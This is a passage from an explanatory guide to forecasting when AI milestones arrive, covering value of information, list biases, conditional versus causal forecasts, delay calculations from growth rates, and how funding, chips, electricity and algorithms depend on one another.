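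The entropy H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is a standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p. It is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

The forecaster in the earlier funding example, who gives the milestone a 52.5% chance of arriving by 2030, compares two entries.

- Funding has a 25% chance of falling. The milestone's chance is 30% if it falls and 60% if it doesn't. Knowing the answer would remove about 5% of her uncertainty.
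- A major war has a 1% chance of happening and would cut the milestone's chance to 5%. Knowing the answer would remove about 0.8%.

The war would move her forecast more than twice as far, but funding deserves more of her time.

#### What the study found

After a later survey added more questions, the superforecasters had rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten website questions. Among questions about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

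The comparison is biased towards the interview questions, because the researchers chose most of them for scoring well in the screening with the superforecasters, the experts' stand-ins or both. They chose the website questions for their popularity. The result still suggests that popular questions make a poor list of factors, but it doesn't show that an average interview question is nine times better.

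The individual rankings are even less certain. Among the superforecasters, the question about restrictions on people's lives came first for 2030 with an average score of 3.6%, but without one person's score of 25%, the average falls to about 0.5%. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The screening was also a poor predictor of what the experts would value, since one of the two low-scoring questions picked at random came second in their ranking for 2030. A forecaster can apply the measure to her own probabilities, but the study's order of importance is too uncertain to adopt.

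People also interpreted the same event differently. One question was whether, by 2070, there would still be no AGI that had passed a set of tests for capability and safety. The experts thought this would make extinction about 1.5 times as likely. The superforecasters thought it would make extinction slightly less likely, perhaps because they took it as a sign that nobody had built AGI. Timeline entries can be ambiguous in the same way. "No company releases a more capable model in 2028" might mean that progress has stopped, or that companies are keeping their best models to themselves. The forecaster has to rewrite the test to distinguish between the two.

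McCaslin and colleagues did not ask whether the events would cause extinction or only signal it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out why this distinction matters. The experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot", an early incident that shows AI to be dangerous, but such an incident might also push governments to act and so reduce the danger. In a timeline forecast, a serious accident could be evidence that models are more capable than people thought, which suggests an earlier date, but it could also cause a ban, which would delay the date. An entry like this needs to be marked as both evidence and cause, with a direction for each.

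#### What happened when the events were combined

Seven superforecasters also gave forecasts for every combination of four highly rated events. In the earlier surveys, each event on its own had multiplied the risk by 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9 on average, respectively. Multiplying these factors together, as if the events were separate, gives about 1,400. Multiplying the group's original average of 0.25% by that number gives a probability of over 300%, which is impossible. When the superforecasters considered all four events together, the factor was 10.7.

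The exact size of the gap means little, because the two sets of figures come from different surveys and use different averages, and a single strong answer raised each of the two largest factors. But the gap is still a clear reason not to multiply effects that people estimated one at a time.

#### Limits of the study

Eight superforecasters and 11 experts are too few to represent either group. In the surveys, every superforecaster put the risk of extinction below 1% and every expert put it at 5% or more, with one exception. The study therefore can't show whether the groups valued different events because of their training or because of what they already believed. Two of the seven superforecasters also roughly quadrupled their overall estimates between surveys.

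Value of information also measures only what people expect would change their minds. It won't be clear whether their minds change as predicted until the first questions resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast four of the events, each paired with the extinction question. The full method is expensive, and the researchers recommend shorter interviews and using only one or two questions from each.

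### How the list biases the forecast

People pay too little attention to causes missing from the list in front of them. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this with a fault tree, a diagram of the ways a system can fail. Their tree covered the reasons a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

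People who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given 39%. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but it put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also failed to allow for the missing branches.

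A timeline forecaster should therefore add one entry for unlisted causes that could hasten the date and another for those that could delay it, and decide how large each should be. Old lists can help her decide if she checks how much of what later moved the date they included. Most of Cotra's seven reasons would not have appeared on a list of future events written in 2020, because they were changes in her own thinking.

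Other people's lists can supply some of the factors you missed, but popular lists miss many too. McCaslin and colleagues compared 31 suggestions from their interviews, all about making AI safe, with 265 questions from forecasting websites. Only two had a close match and five had none, though only one team member judged the matches. The post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another forecaster's list, filling in your own probabilities and seeing what forecast results. If it is very different from your own forecast, one of the lists probably lacks something important.

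#### Collecting reasons on one side

A list can also become lopsided because the forecaster hears and thinks more about one side. Cotra wrote that for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds in which AI moved fast. A forecaster in that position will find it easier to think of hastening factors than delaying ones, whatever the true balance.

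The author says the post *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* did not come from a one-sided search, despite its title. He says he first collected his disagreements with Cotra's report and only then found that they shortened the forecast. That is the right order, though readers have to take his word for it. Forecasters can make it easier to check by publishing the entries they considered and rejected, with the direction in which each would have moved the date.

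#### Splitting one side more finely

Fischhoff and his colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when they saw it as two branches. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler measured the effect by asking students about causes of death. Students who judged "natural causes" as a whole put them at 58% of deaths. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

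On a list of timeline factors, the side with more detail therefore tends to gain weight, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

A forecaster sees a 30% chance of a shortage of computing power, which would delay the milestone by 12 months. She also sees a 30% chance that AI will help with research more than her baseline assumes, which would bring the milestone forward by 12 months. Each factor moves the expected date by 3.6 months, in opposite directions, so they cancel out. She then splits the shortage into three entries, for funding, chips and electricity, and gives each a 15% chance. This example treats the three as independent for simplicity.

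| How she treats the shortage | Average delay | Net effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| One entry at 30% | 3.6 months | None |
| Three entries at 15%, with 12 months' delay if at least one happens | 4.6 months | 1.0 month later |
| Three entries at 15%, with 12 months' delay for each | 5.4 months | 1.8 months later |

In the second row, splitting raised the chance of a shortage from 30% to 39%. To keep it at 30%, she would have needed to give each entry about 11%. The third row adds double counting. If she had split AI's help with research into three entries instead, the same mistakes would have moved the date earlier.

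Splitting can have a different effect when a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of conditions that must all hold, as one estimate for 2043 did with ten conditions. If she is even slightly too pessimistic about each one, a long list makes the result much too low.

Splitting a channel into parts is still useful for finding causes she would otherwise miss. To keep it from changing the weights, she can estimate the probability of the whole channel before dividing it. If the parts then imply a higher probability, she should look for the reason before accepting either figure. She may have remembered a real cause, in which case the first estimate was too low. If she can't name one, she should scale the parts down to fit the first estimate.

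## Estimating how far each factor would move the date

After listing the factors, the forecaster has to estimate how far each one would move the date. She can use judgment, writing one forecast that assumes the factor occurs and another that assumes it doesn't, or she can calculate the change from the growth rate of the trend behind her baseline. Judgment works for any event, including a war or a new law. The calculation works only if the trend's growth rate is known, but anyone can check each step.

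### Forecasting with and without the factor

1. Write down the overall forecast for several dates before thinking about the factor.
2. Estimate the probability that the factor occurs.
3. For the same dates, estimate the milestone's probability if the factor occurs, and then if it doesn't.
4. Combine the two forecasts into a weighted mix, using the law of total probability.
5. Compare the result with the overall forecast from step 1.

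Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

A forecaster sees a 20% chance of a severe shortage of computing power in 2028.

| | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If there is a shortage (20%) | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| If there is no shortage (80%) | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| Weighted mix | 40% | 66% | 78% |
| Her overall forecast from step 1 | 45% | 68% | 78% |

The last two rows should match, but they only do so for 2040. To see what went wrong, she can solve the law of total probability for the chance of a shortage that her overall forecast implies:

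P(F) = [P(T ≤ t | not F) − P(T ≤ t)] / [P(T ≤ t | not F) − P(T ≤ t | F)]

This gives 20% for 2040, 10% for 2035 and 0% for 2030. A shortage has only one probability, so all three dates should give the same figure. Her overall forecast for 2030 implies that a shortage is impossible. She can lower that forecast from 45% to 40%, or decide that her forecast for a world without a shortage was too pessimistic and raise it to about 51%. If her overall forecast had been outside the range of the two conditional forecasts, no probability of a shortage could have reconciled them.

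Some forecasters hold that all forecasting is conditional, because an overall probability is always a weighted average of forecasts for several possible worlds. The common mistake is to imagine only the most likely world and report its forecast as the overall one, as happened here for 2030. The post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* gives an example in which a first guess of 10% becomes 13% after the forecaster works through one related event. According to the post, such a mismatch is a sign that the event is informative, because thinking about it changed the forecaster's mind.

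The post also excludes any factor whose test overlaps with the test for the outcome. If the milestone is an AI that completes month-long tasks, "a model completes three-week tasks" is a poor factor because it measures mostly the same thing.

#### Asking about both worlds in the same way

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave 2047 as the date for machines that outperform humans at every task. That date combines answers to two question formats. Half of the respondents were asked for the probability for set years, and the other half for the year for set probabilities. The 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. A forecaster who used one format to estimate the date with a chip shortage and the other to estimate it without one could therefore find a difference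 of many years that was due to the question format.

She should also average the probabilities rather than the medians. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a long war that rules out the milestone before 2040. Without the war, the milestone has a 40% chance by 2030, 60% by 2035 and 80% by 2040, so the median is between 2032 and 2033. Averaging the probabilities across both cases gives an overall median of about 2036. Averaging the medians, weighted by probability, gives 2038 if the median with a war is 2060, and 2046 if it is 2100. The overall median stays at about 2036 either way, because moving the war median from 2060 to 2100 doesn't change the probability of reaching the milestone by 2036.

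#### Published forecasts for one world only

Like the expert panel's date of 2050, Grace and colleagues' date of 2047 covers only one of the two worlds. It assumes that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of such a disruption, and that it would rule out arrival by 2047, should lower the overall probability of arrival by then from 50% to 45%. This doesn't count disruption twice, because the survey question excluded it.

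METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot that also asked about only one scenario. They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress is to become more than three times as fast if AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. To use the answer in an overall forecast, a reader needs the probability that AI reaches that level by 2027 and a forecast for the case in which it doesn't.

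### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

In February 2023, the forecasting website Metaculus introduced conditional pairs, which let the public forecast an outcome both with and without a given factor (Metaculus, 2023). Each pair has a yes-or-no "parent" question about the factor and a yes-or-no "child" question about the outcome. Forecasters give the child's probability twice, once for each answer to the parent.

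In the launch example, the parent question was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would have at least 5% of the search market by March 2024. The child question was whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's owner, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The Metaculus community put the probability of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

Metaculus scores only the forecast for the world that occurs. If Bing falls short, it ignores the 56% and scores the 44% as it would any other forecast on a yes-or-no question. This has two consequences for anyone who uses pairs to size a factor:

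- The difference between the two forecasts never gets a score. If Bing falls short, a forecaster who had said 90% instead of 56% for the other world would pay no penalty.
- Feedback is scarcest for unlikely factors. If a parent has a 5% chance of resolving yes, about one such pair in 20 will show whether the "yes" forecast was any good. A forecaster short of time has little reason to work on it, even if the event would move the date by years.

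Metaculus builds pairs from questions that already exist on the site, so a reader can check a pair's forecasts against those on the original questions. If the community gave Bing a 10% chance (an invented figure), the pair would imply a chance of about 45% for Alphabet's fall (0.1 × 56% + 0.9 × 44%). A very different figure on the ordinary Alphabet question would mean that the forecasts conflict or that different people made them.

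Metaculus later added conditional continuous questions, which suit timelines better. The parent is a yes-or-no question, but the child's answer can be a number or a date. For example, forecasters can predict when people will reach Mars if SpaceX reaches orbit, and when they will if it doesn't. They enter a probability distribution for each case. For an AI milestone, comparing the two distributions shows whether forecasters expect a factor to delay every possible date or only to make the late dates later.

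### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

Metaculus accepts in its advice on writing pairs that the parent may cause the child or that a third factor may cause both. The 12-point difference between 56% and 44% may therefore not be the effect of Bing's success on Alphabet. If people were leaving ordinary search for chatbots, that shift might both help Bing and hurt Alphabet.

A chip shortage can mislead a timeline forecaster in the same way. Companies run short of chips when a factory fails, but also when demand for AI booms. A boom also brings in money and researchers, so shortages may coincide with early milestones even though a shortage itself slows AI development.

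Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

A boom in demand is 50% likely. A shortage is 60% likely in a boom and 10% likely without one. The table gives the milestone's probability by 2030.

| | Shortage | No shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Boom | 50% | 60% |
| No boom | 20% | 30% |

In both rows, the shortage lowers the forecast by 10 percentage points. But most shortages happen during booms, so learning of a shortage raises the probability of a boom from 50% to 86%. As a result, the forecast is about 46% if there is a shortage and 39% if there isn't. Anyone who mistook this seven-point difference for the effect of a shortage would conclude that chip shortages speed up AI.

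The conditional forecasts are the right ones for working out the overall probability, which is 41.5%. If the forecaster learns only that chips are short, she should raise her forecast to 46%, because a shortage is a sign of a boom. But if she already knows of a boom, her forecast should be 54%, and news of a shortage should lower it to 50%. If she instead adds the four or so points by which a shortage alone would have raised her forecast, she counts the boom twice and gets about 58%, raising her forecast when the shortage should have lowered it.

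### How to word a question about the effect

To ask for the effect, the question has to fix what came before the event and give the event a cause unrelated to anything else on the list. For a chip shortage, it might read:

"Suppose demand for AI chips through the end of 2027 is as you now expect. In January 2028, an earthquake closes factories that make half the world's AI chips. When would the milestone arrive? When would it have arrived without the earthquake?"

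An earthquake isn't evidence about demand, so the answer won't be mixed with the effect of learning that demand is booming. The same person gives both dates, so differences between forecasters don't affect the comparison. The question leaves open what happens after the earthquake because companies may respond by buying older chips, sharing factories or improving their software, and these responses are part of the effect. If the question ends with "all else equal", people may rule them out and overestimate the delay.

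Forecasters have a good objection to questions of this kind. At most one of the two worlds will occur, so nobody can ever score the difference between them. Where a track record matters more than a clean estimate of the effect, the forecaster can put the common cause into the condition instead:

- If chip orders grow by at least 50% in 2028 and deliveries fall short, when will the milestone arrive?
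- If chip orders grow by at least 50% in 2028 and deliveries keep up, when will the milestone arrive?

Both questions are about a boom, so the difference between the answers is closer to the effect of the shortage, and a website can score the answer whose condition comes true. The drawback is that this takes more questions, each less likely to apply. Other common causes may also remain. For example, a trade war might cause deliveries to fall short and also harm AI research in other ways.

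### Working out a delay from growth rates

If the baseline comes from a trend, the forecaster can calculate a delay directly.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

The milestone is eight doublings of the time horizon away. Each doubling takes four months, so the baseline is 32 months. A factor then halves the growth rate, so each doubling takes eight months.

- If growth slows at the start, eight doublings take 64 months, a delay of 32 months.
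- If growth slows in month 12, three doublings are already complete. The other five take 40 months, so the milestone arrives in month 52, a delay of 20 months.

Let B be the baseline in months, s the month in which the rate changes and r the new rate as a share of the old one. If s comes before B, the new arrival time is

s + (B − s) / r.

The following table applies the formula to milestones at three distances, with the arrival times in months.

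| Distance to the milestone | No slowdown | Half speed from the start | Half speed from month 12 | Half speed from month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 16 | 32 | 20 | 16 |
| 8 doublings | 32 | 64 | 52 | 40 |
| 12 doublings | 48 | 96 | 84 | 72 |

A slowdown from month 12 costs four months for the nearest milestone and 36 months for the furthest. "A chip shortage would delay AI by two years" is therefore incomplete without a start date and a milestone. For the same reason, a forecaster can't copy the size of a delay from someone with a different baseline. She can copy the assumed growth rate and redo the calculation. (Two slowdowns at once would also change each other's size, because one would act on a trend that the other had already slowed.)

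#### Temporary slowdowns and one-off losses

If growth recovers, the distance to the milestone matters much less. Twelve months at half speed produce only six months of progress, so the milestone arrives six months late whether it was three years away or ten, as long as the slowdown ends before the milestone is reached.

A one-off loss works in a similar way. Suppose that computing power doubles every six months and accounts for half of all progress. If companies suddenly lose half their chips and growth then continues at its old rate, they are six months behind on computing power, which delays overall progress by about three months. If they keep their chips but computing power now doubles only once a year, overall progress runs at 75% of its old speed, and the 32-month baseline becomes about 43 months, a delay of 11 months. "Half as much computing power" and "half as much growth in computing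 power" are easy to confuse, but the second causes a much longer delay here. Both results depend on the assumed share of progress that comes from computing power, which is the hard thing to establish in any study of compute slowdowns.

#### From one delay to a whole distribution

A slowdown delays a milestone by more than an equal speed-up brings it forward. If the growth rate doubles in month 12 instead of halving, the remaining five doublings take ten months and the milestone arrives in month 22, ten months early. Halving the rate made it 20 months late. The two don't cancel out, so a forecaster who thinks them equally likely has an average arrival time of 37 months, five months later than her baseline.

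The forecaster also shouldn't add the same delay to every date in her distribution. Suppose her baseline gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by month 16, 50% by month 32 and 90% by month 80. If growth runs at half speed from month 12, these dates become months 20, 52 and 148. The delays are 4, 20 and 68 months, and the 80% interval doubles in width. Adding 20 months to all three dates would have made her underestimate the chances of both an early arrival and a very late one.

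The calculation gives her the distribution of dates if the factor occurs. She still has to use judgment to estimate how likely the factor is, and can then mix the two distributions as before.

### How researchers rated the loss of half an input

To do the calculation, a forecaster has to know how much a factor would slow progress. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked machine learning researchers how much less progress there would have been if AI research had received less of one input over the previous decade. The survey had 738 respondents, but each saw only a random selection of its questions.

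The last column of the table converts the median answers into arrival times for the 32-month example, with the change starting in month 12. It assumes that a 25% loss of progress means growth at 75% of the old rate.

| Imagined change | Median loss of progress | Arrival time |
|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25% | 39 months |
| Hardware costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% | 62 months |
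| Half the work on training data | 50% | 52 months |
| Half the funding | 35% | 43 months |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50% | 52 months |

The researcher and funding questions halve an amount, but the hardware question halves an exponential trend, since a fivefold fall is about half of a twentyfold one on a logarithmic scale. The 60% for hardware and the 25% for researchers therefore don't show that hardware matters more than twice as much.

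#### Why the answers do not add up

The five losses add up to 220%, although no one can lose more than 100% of the progress. Adding them is wrong for at least three reasons.

Some of the inputs overlap. Funding pays for researchers, chips and data, and researchers produce better algorithms. But leaving out funding and algorithms still gives 135%, so overlap can't be the whole explanation.

The inputs also depend on one another to be useful. In the extreme case where AI research needs all five in fixed proportions, halving any one of them halves progress. A well-informed respondent would then answer 50% for each input. The answers would add up to 250%, even though halving all five inputs together would still reduce progress by only 50%. A total above 100% therefore doesn't prove that the respondents were wrong about any single input.

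Finally, the figures are medians from different groups of people, and even perfectly consistent people can produce medians that don't add up.

The estimated delay depends heavily on how the forecaster combines the answers. In the 32-month example, adding the five delays gives 87 months. Multiplying the five growth rates leaves progress at about 5% of its old speed and gives a delay of more than 32 years. If only the scarcest input matters, the delay is the 30 months from hardware alone. The survey results don't show which estimate is closest, because none of the questions covered two inputs at once.

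Researchers at MIT FutureTech warned about this kind of problem when reporting a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes if nothing changes. The researchers told readers not to combine the probabilities into one figure, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

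#### Later surveys

Grace and colleagues repeated the five questions in 2023. Respondents again thought that slower falls in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most. Researcher effort and algorithms now came last, although algorithms had tied for second place in 2022. Because the order changed this much in just over a year, it is a weak basis for ranking the factors.

The individual answers also varied widely. Far more people than the researchers expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the questions. It is hard to believe that half the researcher effort would have produced no progress at all. Grace and colleagues argue that the fairly even results are evidence against the idea that cheap computing is the main driver of AI progress. This evidence is weak, since confused answers could also make the inputs look more alike than they are.

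The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) leaves the input questions out of its main results. It is unclear whether AI Impacts' next survey, published in September 2026, repeated them. A Hungarian news article about the survey, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), covers its forecasts of arrival dates and risks but doesn't mention the inputs. Even if the survey did repeat the questions, its 1,580 respondents answered in December 2024, so their answers would be weak evidence of how progress depends on human researchers now that AI does more of the research.

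## How funding, chips, power and algorithms depend on one another

Survey answers about single inputs don't add up because the inputs depend on one another. To see how, the forecaster can draw her factors as a diagram of causes:

1. Write each factor as a quantity that can rise or fall. "Chip shortage" becomes "chips delivered to AI companies".
2. Draw an arrow from one quantity to another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. Two quantities that merely tend to move together get no arrow.
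3. Mark the arrow with a plus if both move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. Note how long the effect takes.
4. Add a rough strength to the arrows that matter most.

For the factors in this section, the main arrows are:

- investor confidence → funding → chips → computing power in use
- investor confidence → power contracts → electricity → computing power in use
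- computing power in use → capability
- computing power in use → algorithms → capability
- capability → revenue → funding

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws AI progress in this way and gives each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect when the cause rises by 1%. Elasticities multiply along a path and add across separate paths between the same two quantities. If 1% more funding buys 0.8% more chips, and 1% more chips raises capability by 0.5%, 1% more funding raises capability by 0.4% along that path.

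### A chain: funding buys chips

In a chain, each quantity acts through the next one. With the elasticities above, a 10% fall in funding means 8% fewer chips and 4% less capability. A forecaster who lists "less funding" and "fewer chips" separately subtracts 4% for each, or 8% in total. Once she knows how many chips the companies will receive, knowing their funding does not improve her estimate of their computing power. Funding needs a separate adjustment only if it also affects capability in another way, for example by paying researchers.

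Spending in 2026 shows how strong the link from funding to chips is, and also how it can mislead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the year rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October.

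If prices rose too, computing power grew by less than these figures suggest. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that some memory chips cost ten times as much as a year earlier. The price of renting computing power had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. Part of the extra spending only covers higher prices, so the forecaster needs the number of chips.

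Extra funding also buys fewer additional chips as companies use up the spare supply. Habryka's *AI Timelines* summarises an older dialogue on this between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. At the time, AI companies could scale up by buying more of the computing power that was readily available. Within a few years, further growth was expected to require the chip industry itself to expand, which money alone could not easily speed up.

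Late data centres can also reduce spending. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. A forecaster who treated the cut as a loss of funding and then added a delay for late data centres would count the late deliveries twice.

### A common cause: investor confidence

Chip orders and power contracts can fall together without either causing the other, because both depend on investors' confidence in AI. That dependence grew in 2026 as the largest buyers ran out of spare cash. According to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, four of these buyers invested $497 billion in the first nine months, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their businesses generated. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over.

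Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and shareholders. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. Bank of America estimates that investment could reach $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow would cover. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the four lost almost $900 billion of market value after their October results. The losses show that investors are watching the spending closely, but not that funding is about to fall.

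Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

Investors have a 20% chance of losing confidence. If they do, AI companies have a 70% chance of cutting their chip orders and a 60% chance of cancelling power contracts. If they don't, the chance of each is 10%. Overall, the chance is 22% for a cut in chip orders and 20% for cancelled power contracts.

| Outcome | With the common cause | If she treats them as independent |
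|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Exactly one happens | 23.6% | 33.2% |
| Neither happens | 67.2% | 62.4% |

Listing the two separately makes the worst outcome look half as likely as it is. It also understates the chance of the best outcome, so her forecast is too narrow on both sides, even though each probability on her list is correct.

News about either chip orders or power contracts changes the forecast for the other. If a forecaster learns only that companies have cut chip orders, the chance of cancelled power contracts rises from 20% to 42%. If she already knows that investors have lost confidence, the chance is already 60%, and learning about the cut in orders doesn't raise it further.

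Companies with long-term supply contracts may keep receiving chips for some time after they lose investors' confidence. According to Hindustan Times, memory makers now ask for binding contracts of up to five years, with 25–30% of the price paid in advance.

### A bottleneck: the scarcest input sets the pace

A data centre needs chips, electricity and a finished building, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. If AI companies have chips for 10 gigawatts of data centres but electricity for only 8, they can run 8. Losing a tenth of the chips wouldn't reduce their computing power, but losing a tenth of the electricity would reduce it by a tenth. Doubling the electricity supply would let them run only 10 gigawatts, because they would have no chips for more.

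A forecaster who adds a separate delay for each shortage overestimates the total delay, because only the scarcest input causes a delay. She also overestimates the benefit of ending the electricity shortage if she assumes that it would remove all constraints.

Both inputs were scarce in 2026. On the chip side, the shortage was in memory:

- SK Hynix, one of the three main makers, has sold its output through 2029 and expects supply to fall short of demand through 2030, Hindustan Times reports.
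- The industry's capacity for DRAM, the main type of memory, will grow by only about 50% between 2026 and 2028, according to the analysis firm Counterpoint Research.
- The high-bandwidth memory in AI chips uses the same silicon wafers as ordinary memory, as Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* explains. Micron, another of the three, expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

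The evidence for electricity as the limit is more mixed. In Asianet Newsable's *BE, VRT, VST And Other Power Stocks Rally*, Elon Musk describes power, cooling and infrastructure as a tighter constraint than chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls power "one of the major bottlenecks" and says that bottlenecks keep shifting, from wafers to memory to optical components. Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang's company makes the chips and Musk's is building its own power supply. Gillett (2026) argues in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* that the United States has enough electricity but can't get it to where data centres need it. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the International Energy Agency also sees the grid as a significant bottleneck, because transmission lines take much longer to build than power plants.

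The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned data-centre capacity may be built in the near term. If so, companies could end up with chips and nowhere to run them, and the memory shortage would stop mattering for a while. The shortage could also reverse. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that new factories could eventually leave the industry with too much capacity. Export controls and local limits on data centres affect these same dependencies.

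#### When a bottleneck meets a common cause

Dependence between scarce inputs can raise the amount of computing power a forecast should expect. Suppose (with invented numbers) that there will be enough chips for either 8 or 12 gigawatts, with equal probability, and that the same is true of electricity, so each averages 10. The scarcer of the two limits how much computing power can be used. If they are independent, both reach 12 only a quarter of the time, and computing power in use averages 9 gigawatts. If both depend entirely on investor confidence, both reach 12 half the time, and the average is 10.

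Treating the two inputs as independent would make a forecaster too pessimistic about the average, because she would imagine many worlds in which one input goes unused because the other is missing. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the inputs combine, so she can't correct for dependence by always making the forecast later.

### A feedback: capability raises revenue, which raises funding

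More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, which leads to more capable models. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

These figures have three weaknesses as evidence of a stronger feedback. First, much of the acceleration comes from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, and Anthropic may slow down now that it has less market share left to take. Second, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 81-fold in the first quarter, which Todd thinks it can't sustain because there isn't enough computing power to serve the customers. Third, revenue pays for only part of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies get most of their funding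 from outside investors, so the feedback currently depends largely on how much investors expect future models to earn.

Example (an illustration, with invented numbers):

A new training method raises capability by 10% on some index. Revenue rises as a result, the companies buy more chips, and the extra chips add another 4%. That 4% brings in more revenue and adds 1.6%, and so on. The total is

10 + 4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7%.

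If a forecaster lists better models, higher revenue and more investment as three separate factors, she counts 10% for the first and 4% for each of the others, or 18% in total. The correct figure after one turn of the loop is 14%, because revenue and investment are steps that lead to the same 4%. Later turns may come too late to matter. If it takes two years to turn revenue into a working data centre, a forecast for 2028 should include one turn at most.

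Revenue was already paying for chips during the years that set the baseline's trend, so only a stronger or weaker loop is a reason to move the date. The loop also works in reverse. Google's management has said its AI answers and chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua, and its parent company's shares fell 13% after the October results.

### How a compute slowdown also slows algorithms

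Of these dependencies, the effect of computing power on algorithms may change a forecast the most. In the earlier 32-month example, computing power accounted for half of progress, and halving its growth rate while algorithms kept improving at their old pace delayed the milestone to month 43. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that algorithms would slow down too. In the example, that moves the milestone to month 64.

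#### The model

The model has two equations. In the first, METR's time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C).

The second describes how fast algorithms improve, where E is the computing power that researchers spend on experiments:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The result follows in four steps:

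1. The growth rate of the time horizon is the growth rate of training compute plus that of algorithmic efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of the horizon with respect to compute.
2. Because ideas get harder to find, a constant amount of experimental compute would produce slower and slower progress. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, companies have to keep adding experimental compute. In the long run, efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute does.
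3. If companies divide their computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate.
4. The horizon and computing power have each grown at a steady rate since 2019, so the elasticity must have been constant. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth is proportional to the growth of computing power.

Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. The paper's appendix sets λ/β to 0.95, which means that about half of the horizon's growth comes from larger training runs and half from algorithms that companies discovered by running more experiments. Slower growth in computing power then delays the milestone both by limiting training runs and by slowing algorithmic progress. A forecaster who gives slower computing growth and slower algorithmic progress independent probabilities makes the same mistake as in the example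 with chip orders and power contracts, because the two are one factor.

#### The data

The paper estimates how much computing power OpenAI used for training and experiments from 2018 to 2025. It estimates the company's spending from tax filings and data from the research organisation Epoch AI, then converts dollars into amounts of computation. The time horizon figures are METR's measurements. Each series lies close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

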